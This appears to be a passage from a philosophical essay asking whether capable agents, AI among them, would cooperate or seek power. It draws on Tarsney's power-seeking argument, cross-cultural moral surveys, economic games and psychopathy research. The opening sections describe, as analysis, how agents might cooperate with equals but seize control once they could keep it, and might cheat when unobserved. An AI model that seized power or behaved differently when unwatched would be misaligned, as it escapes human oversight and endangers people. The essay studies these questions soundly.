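Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that agents converge on seeking power, but shows that it often yields no prediction. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. An agent that maximises its expected payoff would never do worse by choosing a position that lets it do everything another position does and more. But in most real choices, each option allows some things that the others rule out.

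A small version of the example in his proof illustrates this. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position the agent has a veto, so it can rule out any one outcome and leave each of the others with a 1/3 chance. In another position it has a boost, so it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave each of the others with a 1/6 chance. The table gives the expected payoffs for two agents, who value each outcome at either 1 or 0.

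| | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to please: values three of the outcomes at 1** | 1 | 5/6 |
| **Hard to please: values only one outcome at 1** | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please prefers the veto, because it only needs to avoid one bad outcome, while the other agent prefers the boost. So we can't predict which position an agent will choose without knowing something about what it wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power avoids this problem.

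The problem mostly disappears with absolute power, which would let an agent bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for the agent, whatever it wanted, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the prediction that agents will seek power is stronger for those with a good chance of gaining that much, unless their prospects are already very good or the attempt would require them to risk or give up a great deal. The prediction is much less informative in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and means giving up things like a quiet private life.

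This is the same pattern as in the takeover example, where cooperation depended on the stronger side's chance of winning. It suggests that each of the rival predictions may be right in different circumstances. Agents with very different goals could all cooperate while they are dealing with equals, and all take control once they have a good chance of keeping it.

### Where the three positions part

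Those who think capability brings cooperativeness see human moral codes as solutions that any capable agents would need. Those who think cooperation is a bargain see these codes as terms that suit creatures of roughly equal strength. A defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept the bargaining explanation and add that human kindness reflects the history of one species. The failures of psychopaths support Railton if they come from a lack of concern for others, but not if they come mostly from impulsiveness. People also disagree about whether AI systems will share the conditions that make humans cooperate, such as needing one another and being unable to overpower everyone else. The bargaining view depends most on the answer, but Railton's view depends on it too. The positions also lead to different expectations about what AI systems will do when cheating would benefit them and nobody seems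 to be watching. Observing this is the most direct test of how current systems behave, but it can't settle what every possible capable agent would want.

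## What the moral codes of human societies show

The premise that moral codes everywhere prescribe cooperation rests mostly on a survey of 60 societies by Curry and colleagues. The survey's result was nearly unanimous, but it depends on a broad definition of cooperation.

### The survey of 60 societies

Curry and colleagues tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They looked for seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting what others already possess.

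Bravery and deference are on this list because two rivals can avoid a damaging fight if the stronger one shows his strength and the weaker one gives way, which leaves both better off than fighting would. In this sense, a tenant who bows to a landlord because the landlord could have him beaten is cooperating. Bravery and deference account for 234 of the 961 favourable judgements, or nearly a quarter. Revenge also counts, as a form of reciprocity.

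The material came from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' accounts of different societies. The 60 societies are a random sample from six world regions. Each had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and a trained ethnographer who knew the language had lived there for more than a year. The researchers collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms and checked whether each one presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. The phrase "family loyalty" or "property rights" alone counted as approval, so some of the 961 judgements may reflect an ethnographer's choice of words more than the views of the people described.

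Two of the researchers coded all the paragraphs, and a third person who didn't know the hypothesis coded the 1,426 that seemed relevant. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For dividing disputed resources it was 0.14, because the third coder had counted any kind of sharing. The coders then discussed their discrepancies until they agreed. They had sometimes disagreed about whether a paragraph contained a moral judgement, but never about whether the judgement was favourable. So the finding that nearly all the judgements were favourable is more reliable than the exact counts.

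The one exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia. An ethnographer reported that they admired a man who stole openly, because it showed he was dominant and unafraid of others. Curry and colleagues suggest that respect for strength outweighed respect for property in this case, and point to seven other passages in which the Chuuk approve of respecting property. This may be right, but their theory says that people condemn one form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a larger one, and it is hard to see what larger cooperation an open theft serves.

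The evidence also had many gaps. The researchers found evidence for 264 of the 420 possible combinations of society and behaviour (about 63%), an average of 4.4 of the seven behaviours per society. At least one society had evidence for only one. They think most of the gaps come from thin records, which is reasonable, since societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to show more of the behaviours. Nobody found a society that condemned any of the seven. In the paper, they call the behaviours "plausible candidates for universal moral rules". Curry went further in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2019), saying that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". The paper's more cautious wording is better because of the gaps in the evidence.

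### Counting moral words in 256 societies

*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the survey to 256 societies by using a computer to measure how often certain words appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The word lists covered each of the seven values and the corresponding vices, and included "gallant" for heroism, "fealty" for deference and "free riders" for failures of reciprocity. The table compares the results with the earlier ones.

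| Behaviour | Favourable judgements, by hand | Share of 60 societies, by hand | Same 60 societies, by word count | All 256 societies, by word count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 214 | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 151 | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (with generosity in the word counts) | 101 | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 133 | 58% | 92% | 84% |
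| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% | 85% | 78% |

Word counts don't distinguish praise from blame, so "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The larger study therefore shows that these subjects come up in most places, but it can't confirm that approval is nearly unanimous.

It isn't very accurate about that either. Predictions from the word counts matched the hand coding about 80% of the time, but mostly because any given value is absent from most paragraphs. For family values, the predictions included 110 of the 138 paragraphs that human coders had identified, along with 469 that the coders had not. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds too many morals, but argue that the error should be about the same in the new societies and that the values are therefore about as common there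 as in the original 60. This inference is rough, since the program found reciprocity in 88% of the original societies but in 69% of the new ones.

The archive's faults also affect both studies. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a paper on belief in punishing gods, warns that databases of this kind have systematically missing data, unrepresentative samples and outdated coding schemes.

The passages that Alfano and colleagues read for themselves are more informative than the counts. The !Kung San of southern Africa, for example, attach no value to fighting, and a violent or proud man is a misfit among them. Pashtun adults in one account encourage children to steal and regard successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. A Bedouin who steals his enemy's cattle can be proud of it. The researchers interpret such cases as one value overriding another, but a simpler explanation of the Bedouin case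 is that the rule against theft doesn't protect enemies.

The frequency of moral words also varied little between hunter-gatherer, herding, farming and commercial societies. Alfano and colleagues take this as evidence that morality is universal. The finding gives less support to the idea that cooperativeness increases with capability, because a commercial society can do far more than a band of hunter-gatherers, yet its people don't seem to moralise about cooperation much more. A defender of that idea could answer that people everywhere are about equally intelligent, and that the useful comparison is between humans and other animals.

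### Whether morality is mostly about cooperation

When the 60-society survey was published, the psychologist Paul Bloom commented that moral codes cover much besides cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban also commented, arguing that some moral rules do harm. Their example was the ban on killing cows in India, which they say has led to overgrazing and starvation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* criticizes the theory for neglecting disgust, and *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether theories of this kind represent the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies.

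Curry and colleagues reply that people moralise disgust only when it helps with a problem of cooperation, such as getting neighbours to dispose of corpses safely. They suggest that rules about sex often settle conflicts over partners or protect the joint work of raising children, and that people may see cows as family members or signs of wealth. They present these explanations as hypotheses for future research, which seems right, because with seven kinds of cooperation to choose from, it is fairly easy to think of one that fits almost any rule.

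The question of capable agents depends more on whether cooperative rules exist because they are useful, and to whom, than on whether moral codes also contain rules about other things. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another before they split the earnings. The one who did more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. Curry and colleagues accept this, and say their theory predicts that people will prefer whichever cooperative arrangement benefits them most. So even the leading defenders of the view that morality is cooperation expect people to bargain over the terms of cooperation.

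### How people play for money

Economic games show what people do when cooperating costs them money. Around 2000, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran such games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and small farmers. In the *ultimatum game*, the first player offers the second a share of a sum of money. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish first player who expected this would offer as little as possible.

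People didn't play like this in any of the 15 societies. But the average offer ranged from about 26% of the money among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to about 58% among the people of Lamalera in Indonesia. Machiguenga families traditionally provide for themselves, while the Lamalerans hunt whales in large crews and have detailed rules for sharing the catch. People generally offered more in societies where they had to cooperate beyond the family to make a living and where they bought and sold more in markets. Individual economic and demographic characteristics didn't consistently explain how people played. This pattern fits better with the view that cooperation depends on needing other people than with the view that it comes with individual ability.

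A large offer in the ultimatum game may also be strategic, because the proposer may fear that the other player will reject a small one. The *dictator game* removes this motive, because one player decides how much to give an anonymous person, who cannot reject the offer. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* (Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues, 2020) combined 17 such studies from different societies and found that people gave away about 35% on average. Nobody could punish them for giving nothing, so something besides strategy, either a norm of sharing or concern for the recipient, seems to explain why they gave.

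The games are an imperfect guide to ordinary life. Ju/'hoansi players in southern Africa are rather selfish in them, although they share all the time at home. Cash may also be scarce and precious to people who would readily share food. It would therefore be a mistake to use these offers to rank societies by kindness.

### The Ik

The Ik, a people of a few thousand who live in the mountains of north-eastern Uganda, are a possible counterexample to the claim that every society values cooperation. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull lived among them between 1964 and 1967, and in *The Mountain People* (1972) he described them as loveless, mean and so selfish that they abandoned children. He blamed their culture, which he thought had adapted to scarcity, and recommended that soldiers round them up in groups of about ten and scatter them across Uganda so that the culture would die out. The book became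 famous, and the biologist Richard Dawkins cited the selfishness of the Ik as an example of how greatly cultures differ.

The linguist Bernd Heine visited the Ik in 1983, and so little matched Turnbull's account that he sometimes felt he was dealing with a different people. Townsend and colleagues visited between 2016 and 2018 and saw the Ik regularly share food, water, beer, clothing and money. The Ik have a saying that it is good to share, and they feel obliged to take in people who need a home. They once permanently accepted a widow and her baby from the Turkana, a neighbouring people who often raid them.

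The researchers also had 120 Ik adults play the dictator game with about a day's wages, 30 in each of four versions. In the plain version, players gave about 23%. Players gave significantly more in the version where the researchers first asked about earth spirits, which many Ik say bring misfortune to those who don't share, and then said that the recipient was in need. Neither reminder made a significant difference by itself.

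Townsend and colleagues conclude that the Ik are about as generous as other people. The evidence is decent but not very precise. The 23% is lower than the 35% average from the other 17 studies, but within the 19% to 52% range expected for a new society based on those studies. With a range that wide, only a very stingy group would have stood out. Across all four versions, the Ik gave about 30%, close to the 28% average in a much larger collection of mostly Western experiments.

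Turnbull probably saw the effects of famine. Drought and hunger in 1965 and 1966 killed several of the children and elders he knew, and the researchers think people were too exhausted to cooperate. The Ik are therefore no longer an example of a society whose values favour selfishness. Their case also supports Hume's claim that rules of justice stop being useful in extreme scarcity. The Ik normally share more in the hungry season, because anyone may be the next to run out, but this sharing seems to have stopped when nobody had anything to spare. Their norms recovered within 50 years, which suggests that human cooperation is resilient, though it depends on conditions.

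### Outsiders, war and slavery

Even people who follow their moral code faithfully may apply it only to some others. According to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, people generally trust relatives more than neighbours and acquaintances, and trust neighbours and acquaintances more than people from other regions, ethnic groups or countries.

Nationality alone can affect how people cooperate. In *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021) used the prisoner's dilemma to study how people treat compatriots and foreigners. According to the summary in *Behavioral evidence for global consciousness transcending national parochialism*, people favoured their own nationals in 39 of the 42 countries, and to a similar degree. Neither the rule of law nor government effectiveness predicted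 the degree of favouritism. If a society's capability led its members to cooperate more widely, one might expect less favouritism in countries with more effective institutions.

Favouring insiders may also be part of how humans became so cooperative. In a simulation that Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published in 2007, some agents were altruists, who made sacrifices for their group, and some were parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders. Neither trait did well alone, because altruists lost out to their selfish neighbours and parochial agents missed the benefits of dealing with other groups. But agents with both traits fought for their group, and groups with more fighters tended to win wars, so the two traits could spread together. Simulated populations tended to end up either with many such fighters and frequent wars, or with mostly selfish but tolerant agents living in peace.

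A hypothetical example shows how a trait that harms the individuals who have it can spread this way. Suppose one group has 80 fighters and 20 non-fighters, and a second has 20 fighters and 80 non-fighters. They go to war, and a tenth of the fighters on each side die. The first group wins, takes the second's land and doubles in size, while the second shrinks by half.

| | Fighters before | Non-fighters before | Fighters after | Non-fighters after |
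|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winning group** | 80 | 20 | 144 | 40 |
| **Losing group** | 20 | 80 | 9 | 40 |
| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 153 | 80 |

Because fighting is dangerous, the share of fighters falls within each group, from 80% to 78% in one and from 20% to 18% in the other. But their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 66%. The trait spreads because it helps the group by harming another group.

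Choi and Bowles show only that altruism and war could have evolved together. Whether they did depends partly on how often early humans fought, which archaeologists dispute. But if the model is even roughly right, competition between groups made people both willing to make sacrifices for one another and dangerous to outsiders.

Many societies with elaborate moral codes, including some in the survey of 60 societies, have enslaved or conquered others. Curry and colleagues found six of the seven cooperative values among the Akan of West Africa. One Akan people, the Asante, built an empire by conquest in the eighteenth century, and kept and sold slaves. Curry and colleagues also note that societies differed in what people could own, and that in some of them people could own one another. A passage that praised respect for a master's property in slaves would then have counted in the survey as approval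 of cooperation.

The best reply is that the scope of cooperation has widened over time. Nearly every state has now outlawed slavery, and people trade with foreigners on an unprecedented scale. Hume's account of how justice spreads between societies that find it useful to deal with each other explains some of this progress. Capable societies may eventually treat outsiders better, but greater capability didn't lead there directly. Better ships and guns first enabled Europeans to enslave millions of people from Africa, and the same states abolished slavery only several generations later.

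### From human codes to capable agents

Even if every surviving human society has a cooperative code, societies without one may not have lasted long enough for anyone to study. The survey narrows the sample further by including only places where an outsider could live for more than a year. Finding codes in every surviving society therefore doesn't tell us how often a group of capable agents would develop one, since many groups may have failed to.

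A defender can reasonably answer that the link between capability and cooperation is supposed to work this way: if groups without cooperative norms collapsed or lost to their rivals, uncooperative groups do worse. ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* (2020) describes research on whether such competition helps explain why humans cooperate with strangers. This is a good answer for groups that have rivals, but it gives no reason to expect the winners to treat the losers well.

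The 60 societies also aren't 60 independent tests, because neighbouring societies copy one another and related ones inherit the same customs. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce it, but they admit that the sample doesn't fully remove it. Still, the seven values turned up about equally often in every region, including regions whose peoples had little contact for thousands of years, so it would be surprising if all of them had copied a single source.

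This reply addresses copying but not shared ancestry. By these researchers' own account, all humans descend from primates that had lived in groups for 50 million years, and from hunter-gatherers who worked together intensively for about two million. Sixty human societies may be good evidence about humans, but they are close to a single case as evidence about capable agents in general. Other species don't show a close connection between cooperation and intelligence. As *Culture-Gene Coevolution* notes, bees, ants and wasps also cooperate in large groups. Cooperation evidently evolves where it is useful, even among animals that aren't individually very clever.

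A moral code also belongs to a group, whose members can follow it to very different degrees. In the war example, the winning group needed its fighters, but a member who stayed at home was safer than one who fought. The dictator games with the Ik show a similar difference between a group and its members. The Ik gave away about 30% on average, but the most common gift was nothing.

The usual reply is that cheats do badly in a small community, where people know each other. Glowacki (2022) lists reputation among the mechanisms that support cooperation in small-scale societies, along with valuable relationships and institutions for sharing risk. One Ik man explained that if you keep your whole granary to yourself, you will still run out in the hungry season, and then nobody will share with you. This is a convincing reason for most people to cooperate most of the time, but it is the strategic reason,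 so it is weaker for someone who can hide what he has or who will never run out.

The surveys can't show whether the most capable members of a society are also its most cooperative, which would be the most useful evidence. Alfano and colleagues say their archive doesn't let them study differences within a society, such as those between rich and poor, and the survey of 60 societies has the same limitation.

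People everywhere go to great trouble to enforce cooperation, and it is unclear why they would if it came naturally to capable agents. Earlier surveys cited by Curry and colleagues found that 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and that 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate for relatives to avenge a wrong. Most of the Ik whom researchers asked believed that spirits trouble people who don't share. In one Greek village, people drew lots to divide things because they assumed that nobody, not even a brother, could be impartial when his own interests were involved.

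The best reply is that punishment is itself a kind of cooperation. Qirko points out in *The role of culture in evolutionary theories of human cooperation* that people often punish those who don't cooperate, even when doing so leaves them worse off. An entirely selfish person would leave the punishing to others. Hart argues, plausibly, that societies need punishment mainly because of the few who give in to temptation. If he is right, the need for punishment doesn't show that most people cooperate only out of fear. But it does show that human intelligence alone hasn't made everyone cooperate. Punishment also works only on people whom others are able to punish.

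This last point is central to the account of human morality that the economist Herbert Gintis gives in his comment on the survey. He thinks the decisive change was the invention of lethal weapons for hunting. Among chimpanzees, the physically strongest can dominate the rest. Once humans had weapons, any man could kill any other who was asleep, so strength was no longer enough to dominate, and a group could punish a bully at little risk to itself. Leaders then had to persuade people instead of intimidating them. If Gintis is right, early humans became more cooperative partly because a new capability made them more equal. An invention that made one person impossible to harm would presumably have had the opposite effect.

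The evidence therefore suggests only that agents tend to develop and enforce norms favouring their own group when they need one another, can hurt one another and compete with other groups. Human cooperation is not purely strategic, since many people give money to strangers when nobody is watching. But human societies provide little evidence about agents who don't need others or can't be punished, and they give no reason to think that a group's norms will protect outsiders.

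## What the lives of psychopaths show

Research on psychopathy compares people who live in the same society, so it comes closer to showing how well one person does without moral concern than surveys of moral codes, which describe whole societies. Railton cites this research as evidence that people who lack ethical responsiveness are also poor at planning and self-control. But psychologists include some of these problems in the definition of psychopathy, and much of the rest seems to come from impulsiveness.

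### How psychologists measure psychopathy

The psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley published an influential description of psychopathy in the 1940s. The people he described seemed charming and intelligent, but felt no remorse or shame and couldn't love anyone. He didn't think all of them were criminals, or that all criminals were like them. In 1991 the psychologist Robert Hare, who drew heavily on Cleckley, published the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira et al., 2021) says psychologists now regard it as the gold standard for assessing psychopathy.

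An assessor interviews the person, reads their records, and scores them on 20 items. Each item gets 0 if it doesn't apply, 1 if it partly applies, and 2 if it clearly does, so the total ranges from 0 to 40. The usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath is 30, but some European researchers use 25.

*Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, divides 18 of the items into two factors. Factor 1 covers how a person feels about and treats others, and Factor 2 covers an unstable and antisocial way of life.

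| Group of items | Items | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| **Factor 1, interpersonal** | Superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation | 8 |
| **Factor 1, affective** | Lack of remorse, shallow emotions, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
| **Factor 2, lifestyle** | Proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, parasitic lifestyle, lack of realistic long-term goals | 10 |
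| **Factor 2, antisocial** | Poor control of behaviour, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, breaking the terms of release, many kinds of crime | 10 |
| **Neither factor** | Promiscuity, many short marriages | 4 |

None of the items measures intelligence, so a high scorer could be clever or dull.

Estimates of how many people are psychopaths depend heavily on the method. Sanz-García and colleagues combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults outside prisons and clinics, and estimated the prevalence at 4.5%. When they counted only people assessed with the PCL-R, the figure was 1.2%. Many of the other studies used questionnaires, some of which rank people against a reference group. One study counted everyone who scored at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and another set the threshold at two. If scores follow a normal curve, about 7% of people reach the first threshold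 and about 2% reach the second, so the choice of threshold largely determines how many psychopaths a study finds. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions claims as high as 21% for some groups.

Psychopathy is more common among offenders, but the measured rate there also depends on the threshold. *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders* found that 4.2% of the offenders reached 30 on the PCL-R and 15.2% reached 25. Prisoners in North America also tend to score higher than those in Europe.

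Most of the evidence suggests that psychopathy is a matter of degree. Researchers can therefore study psychopathic traits in ordinary employees and students, few of whom would score close to 30 points.

### Failure that is part of the diagnosis

Two of the items on the PCL-R are a parasitic lifestyle and a lack of realistic long-term goals. If a researcher finds that people with high scores seldom support themselves or carry out long-term plans, part of this result is guaranteed, because living off other people and having no plans raised some of those scores.

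The scoring also excludes the people who would be most informative. Consider a swindler who has no remorse or empathy, lies constantly and charms everyone he meets, but is also patient and self-controlled, earns his own living by fraud, and has never been arrested. He can get all 16 points for Factor 1, but few or none for Factor 2. If he gets none, even promiscuity and a string of short marriages would only bring him to 20. To reach 30, a person needs at least ten of the 20 points in Factor 2. So when researchers compare diagnosed psychopaths with other people, the psychopaths can't include anyone without the problems in Factor 2, however callous.

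Cleckley's description has a milder version of the same problem, since it includes failure to follow a life plan. Hare's checklist gives more weight to crime because he developed and tested it with prisoners. Critics argue that this makes criminality too central to the diagnosis. They also suspect that the checklist may predict future crimes because it counts past ones, in which case its judgements of personality would add little to the prediction.

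Those judgements can also be unreliable. Outside controlled research, assessors often disagree about the same person, especially about personality traits, and some research suggests that the scores depend on how empathic the assessor is. A person's score is therefore uncertain evidence of whether they care about others.

The research can be useful despite these criticisms. Researchers can measure callousness and impulsiveness separately, and compare each with something that isn't on the checklist, such as income.

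### Work, money and leadership

The Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development followed about 400 British boys from age 8 to 48. *Psychopathic personality traits and life-success* (Ullrich, Farrington and Coid, 2008) used its data to compare psychopathic traits with status and wealth, measured by things like social class, income, home ownership and whether a man supervised others at work. Impulsive and antisocial men had less of both. Traits related to boldness and social dominance made no clear difference.

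A survey of 2,969 New Zealanders in 2011 and 2012 found a similar division. People high in self-centred impulsivity felt less successful at work, while people high in *fearless dominance*, a mixture of boldness and social confidence, felt more successful. PsyPost's *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with lower occupational prestige* (2022) quotes one of the researchers, Hedwig Eisenbarth, as saying that psychopathy in its full form isn't an advantage, but that psychopathic traits explain little of the difference in people's professional success.

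Psychopathy is also only weakly related to job performance. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples, with 43,907 people in total, to study psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which psychologists call the *dark triad*. The correlation between psychopathy and job performance was −0.10, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. If both follow a normal curve, about 47% of people with above-average psychopathy would perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation between psychopathy and harmful behaviour at work, such as theft, was only 0.07.

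These numbers may understate the effect of severe psychopathy. Many of the samples came from police forces, and the employees varied less in psychopathy than the general population, presumably because the most psychopathic people rarely get or keep such jobs. Also, the most common measure was an old scale from a general personality test, not Hare's checklist.

The pattern is slightly different for leadership. *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019) combined 92 samples and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders but slightly less effective as leaders. In their own summary of the research, Landay and Harms add that a moderate level of these tendencies may be best for leadership, since boldness helps people make difficult decisions. In the combined samples, the tendencies helped men become leaders, whereas women who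 had them were rated less effective. This suggests that how much such traits hurt the people who have them depends partly on what others will tolerate.

Leanne ten Brinke, Aimee Kish and Dacher Keltner studied hedge fund managers, whose results are easy to measure. They rated 101 managers for dark-triad traits from videos of interviews, using signs like erratic displays of emotion, and compared the ratings with the managers' returns between 2005 and 2015. The average return was 7.27% a year, according to Fortune (2017), and managers high in psychopathy fell 0.88 percentage points short of it. Over ten years, a million dollars would grow to about $2.02 million at the average rate and $1.86 million at the lower one, so the profit would be about 16% smaller. *Study of hedge fund managers finds psychopaths make poor investors* (Young, 2017) reports a similar figure, 15%, for managers one standard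 deviation above the mean.

Young notes that the videos gave only a rough indication of personality and that the study period included the global financial crisis, so the result might not hold in calmer times. The managers were also a select group who had already persuaded institutions to trust them with large sums.

Most of these studies measure how useful a person is to somebody else. Investors lose money when a manager's returns are poor, but the manager may still get rich from fees. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) describes research on leaders high in meanness, a combination of callousness, low empathy and aggressive manipulation. According to the title, their teams perform worse, but the leaders still have power. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology's *Best hedge fund managers are not psychopaths or narcissists*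 (2017) mentions an earlier study in which US senators who behaved in psychopathic ways attracted fewer co-sponsors for their bills. This was a disadvantage for the senators themselves, but they had still been elected.

The Cambridge and New Zealand studies measure what people got for themselves, so they are more relevant to whether callous people fail by their own standards. In both studies, the clearest losses were associated with impulsiveness.

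### How psychopathic people play the prisoner's dilemma

Laboratory games let researchers observe how people cooperate instead of relying on their reputations or records. In *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (2008), Mokros, Menner and colleagues had psychopathic offenders from high-security hospitals play a computer-simulated prisoner's dilemma. The offenders defected much more than healthy adults from the general population, and they earned more by doing so.

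If psychopaths were simply bad at pursuing their own interests, one would expect the opposite. But how well a defector does depends on the opponent. Over ten rounds with the usual payoffs, a player who always defects against tit for tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, or 14 in total, whereas a player who always cooperates gets 30. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time whatever the other player does, the defector would get 30 points on average and the cooperator 15. The offenders' success therefore means that their opponent didn't punish defection heavily enough to make cooperation the better strategy. Outside the laboratory, defection may bring heavier punishment, such as angry partners, lost jobs and prison sentences.

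*A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, by Noll, Endrass and colleagues, reports a replication of the result with professional bank traders. So people with respectable careers can also play this way, and doing so in a laboratory is poor evidence that someone can't hold down a job.

*Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, by Rilling, Glenn and colleagues, describes a more realistic test, in which thirty people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with human partners from inside a brain scanner. Those with more psychopathic traits, especially the men, defected more often and were less likely to keep up mutual cooperation. This looks more like the failure Railton has in mind, since lasting cooperation is usually worth more than one successful betrayal. But the study is small, and a player who expects the game to end soon has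 less reason to keep cooperating.

In *The strategy of psychopathy* (2013), Matthew Gervais and colleagues studied milder psychopathic traits in the general population. They suggest that people with these traits might defect only when it suits them, whereas psychologists usually think of psychopaths as defecting unconditionally. They found that people high in *primary psychopathy*, roughly the callous and manipulative side of the condition, defected when a partner was likely to be of low value to them.

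These players seem to have got away with it, since other players were no more likely to defect against them or to predict that they would defect, according to PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021). An agent with good judgement but no concern for others would behave much the same way, cooperating with partners worth keeping and cheating the rest. The experiment can't show whether this strategy would work for years, because people who meet repeatedly have more chances to find each other out.

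### Why psychopaths fail

Someone high in psychopathy might do badly because he is callous, impulsive, or pays too little attention to what will happen if he is caught. Other people may also punish him by firing him, avoiding him or sending him to prison. The repeated game helps to separate these explanations.

In that game, a purely strategic trader does better by staying honest if her discount factor δ is at least 1/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the chance that her customer notices a particular act of cheating. Suppose that *q* is 0.5, so honesty pays if δ is at least 0.67. Three traders care nothing for their customers:

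- The first is patient and attentive. Her discount factor is 0.8 and she knows that *q* is 0.5, so she stays honest.
- The second is impulsive and has a discount factor of only 0.4. She takes the money now and regrets it later.
- The third is patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, but she thinks *q* is only 0.1. At that rate honesty would require a discount factor of 0.91, so she cheats, and her customer catches her more often than she expected.

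All three traders are equally callous, but only the impulsive and inattentive ones cheat when it is bad for them. The first would cheat too if *q* really were 0.1, and she would be right to by her own standards. Punishment differs from the other explanations because it is part of what makes cheating bad for the cheater. It hurts a callous person only if she misjudges it or has bad luck.

The evidence mostly fits this picture. David Zald, who co-authored research on how psychopaths' brains respond to rewards, said that insensitivity to punishment and lack of fear do not predict violence or crime particularly well. Impulsivity, risk-taking and a strong attraction to rewards are more closely linked to both, according to a news report that the Guild of Scientific Troubadours reposted in *Last one alive wins* (2010). The studies of careers also fit this picture.

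Callousness does seem to make people exploit others more, whether or not they are impulsive. In *Psychopathic Traits and the Cheater–Hawk Hypothesis*, people with high scores on Factor 1 were more likely to use exploitative and aggressive strategies, whatever their scores on Factor 2. So callousness may account for much of the harm psychopaths do to others, and impulsiveness for more of the harm they do to themselves.

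A defender of Railton could reply that the two occur together for a reason. Scores on the checklist's two factors correlate at about 0.5, and some psychologists think that a single disorder causes both. Perhaps the ability to imagine how your action will affect someone else is much the same as the ability to imagine how it will affect you next year. If so, an agent that developed one would tend to develop the other. This is plausible for humans, whose brains may well use the same mechanisms for both.

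But a correlation of 0.5 leaves many exceptions. If the scores follow a normal curve, about a third of people who are above average on Factor 1 are below average on Factor 2. A good swindler can also imagine how people will feel without caring about it.

### Callous people who succeed

Researchers use the term *successful psychopathy* for people who have psychopathic traits but do well in life. *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* distinguishes three models of it. In the *differential-severity* model, these people have a milder form of psychopathy. In the *moderated-expression* model, they have psychopathy in full, but something else, such as intelligence or a good upbringing, keeps it from ruining their lives. In the *differential-configuration* model, they have a different mixture of traits, such as plenty of boldness with little impulsiveness.

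The second and third models count against the idea that a person needs moral concern to be capable. They imply that a callous person can succeed if he has enough self-control, whether that self-control is separate from his psychopathy or part of his particular mix of psychopathic traits. The first model is compatible with callousness being harmful in large amounts. Emily Lasko, who studied how psychopathic people control their behaviour, told Big Think that some may be better than others at inhibiting antisocial impulses, which fits the second model best.

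Researchers have not settled on any of the models. *The Development and Validation of the Successful Psychopathy Scale* describes successful psychopathy as poorly understood, with competing theories and little data. Circularity is also a risk in the opposite direction, because researchers who look for psychopathy among successful people will find only the kinds that are compatible with success. To learn how often callous people succeed, researchers would have to start with a group of callous people and follow them.

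Popular accounts exaggerate how common successful psychopaths are. The Big Think article starts from the claim that one in five chief executives is a psychopath, but in the work O'Boyle and colleagues cite, 3.5% of top executives had very high psychopathy scores. Marcus Credé, a co-author of the leadership research, told Iowa State University (2018) that there is "simply no evidence" that psychopaths fill every executive suite.

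Even so, psychopathic traits evidently don't keep people out of demanding jobs. Sanz-García and colleagues describe an online survey of 5,400 people in which company chief executives, lawyers, surgeons, priests and chefs were among the ten occupations with the highest levels of these traits in the United Kingdom. Nurses, physicians and accountants were among the ten with the lowest. Demanding jobs are on both lists, so the lists aren't evidence that callousness falls as work gets harder.

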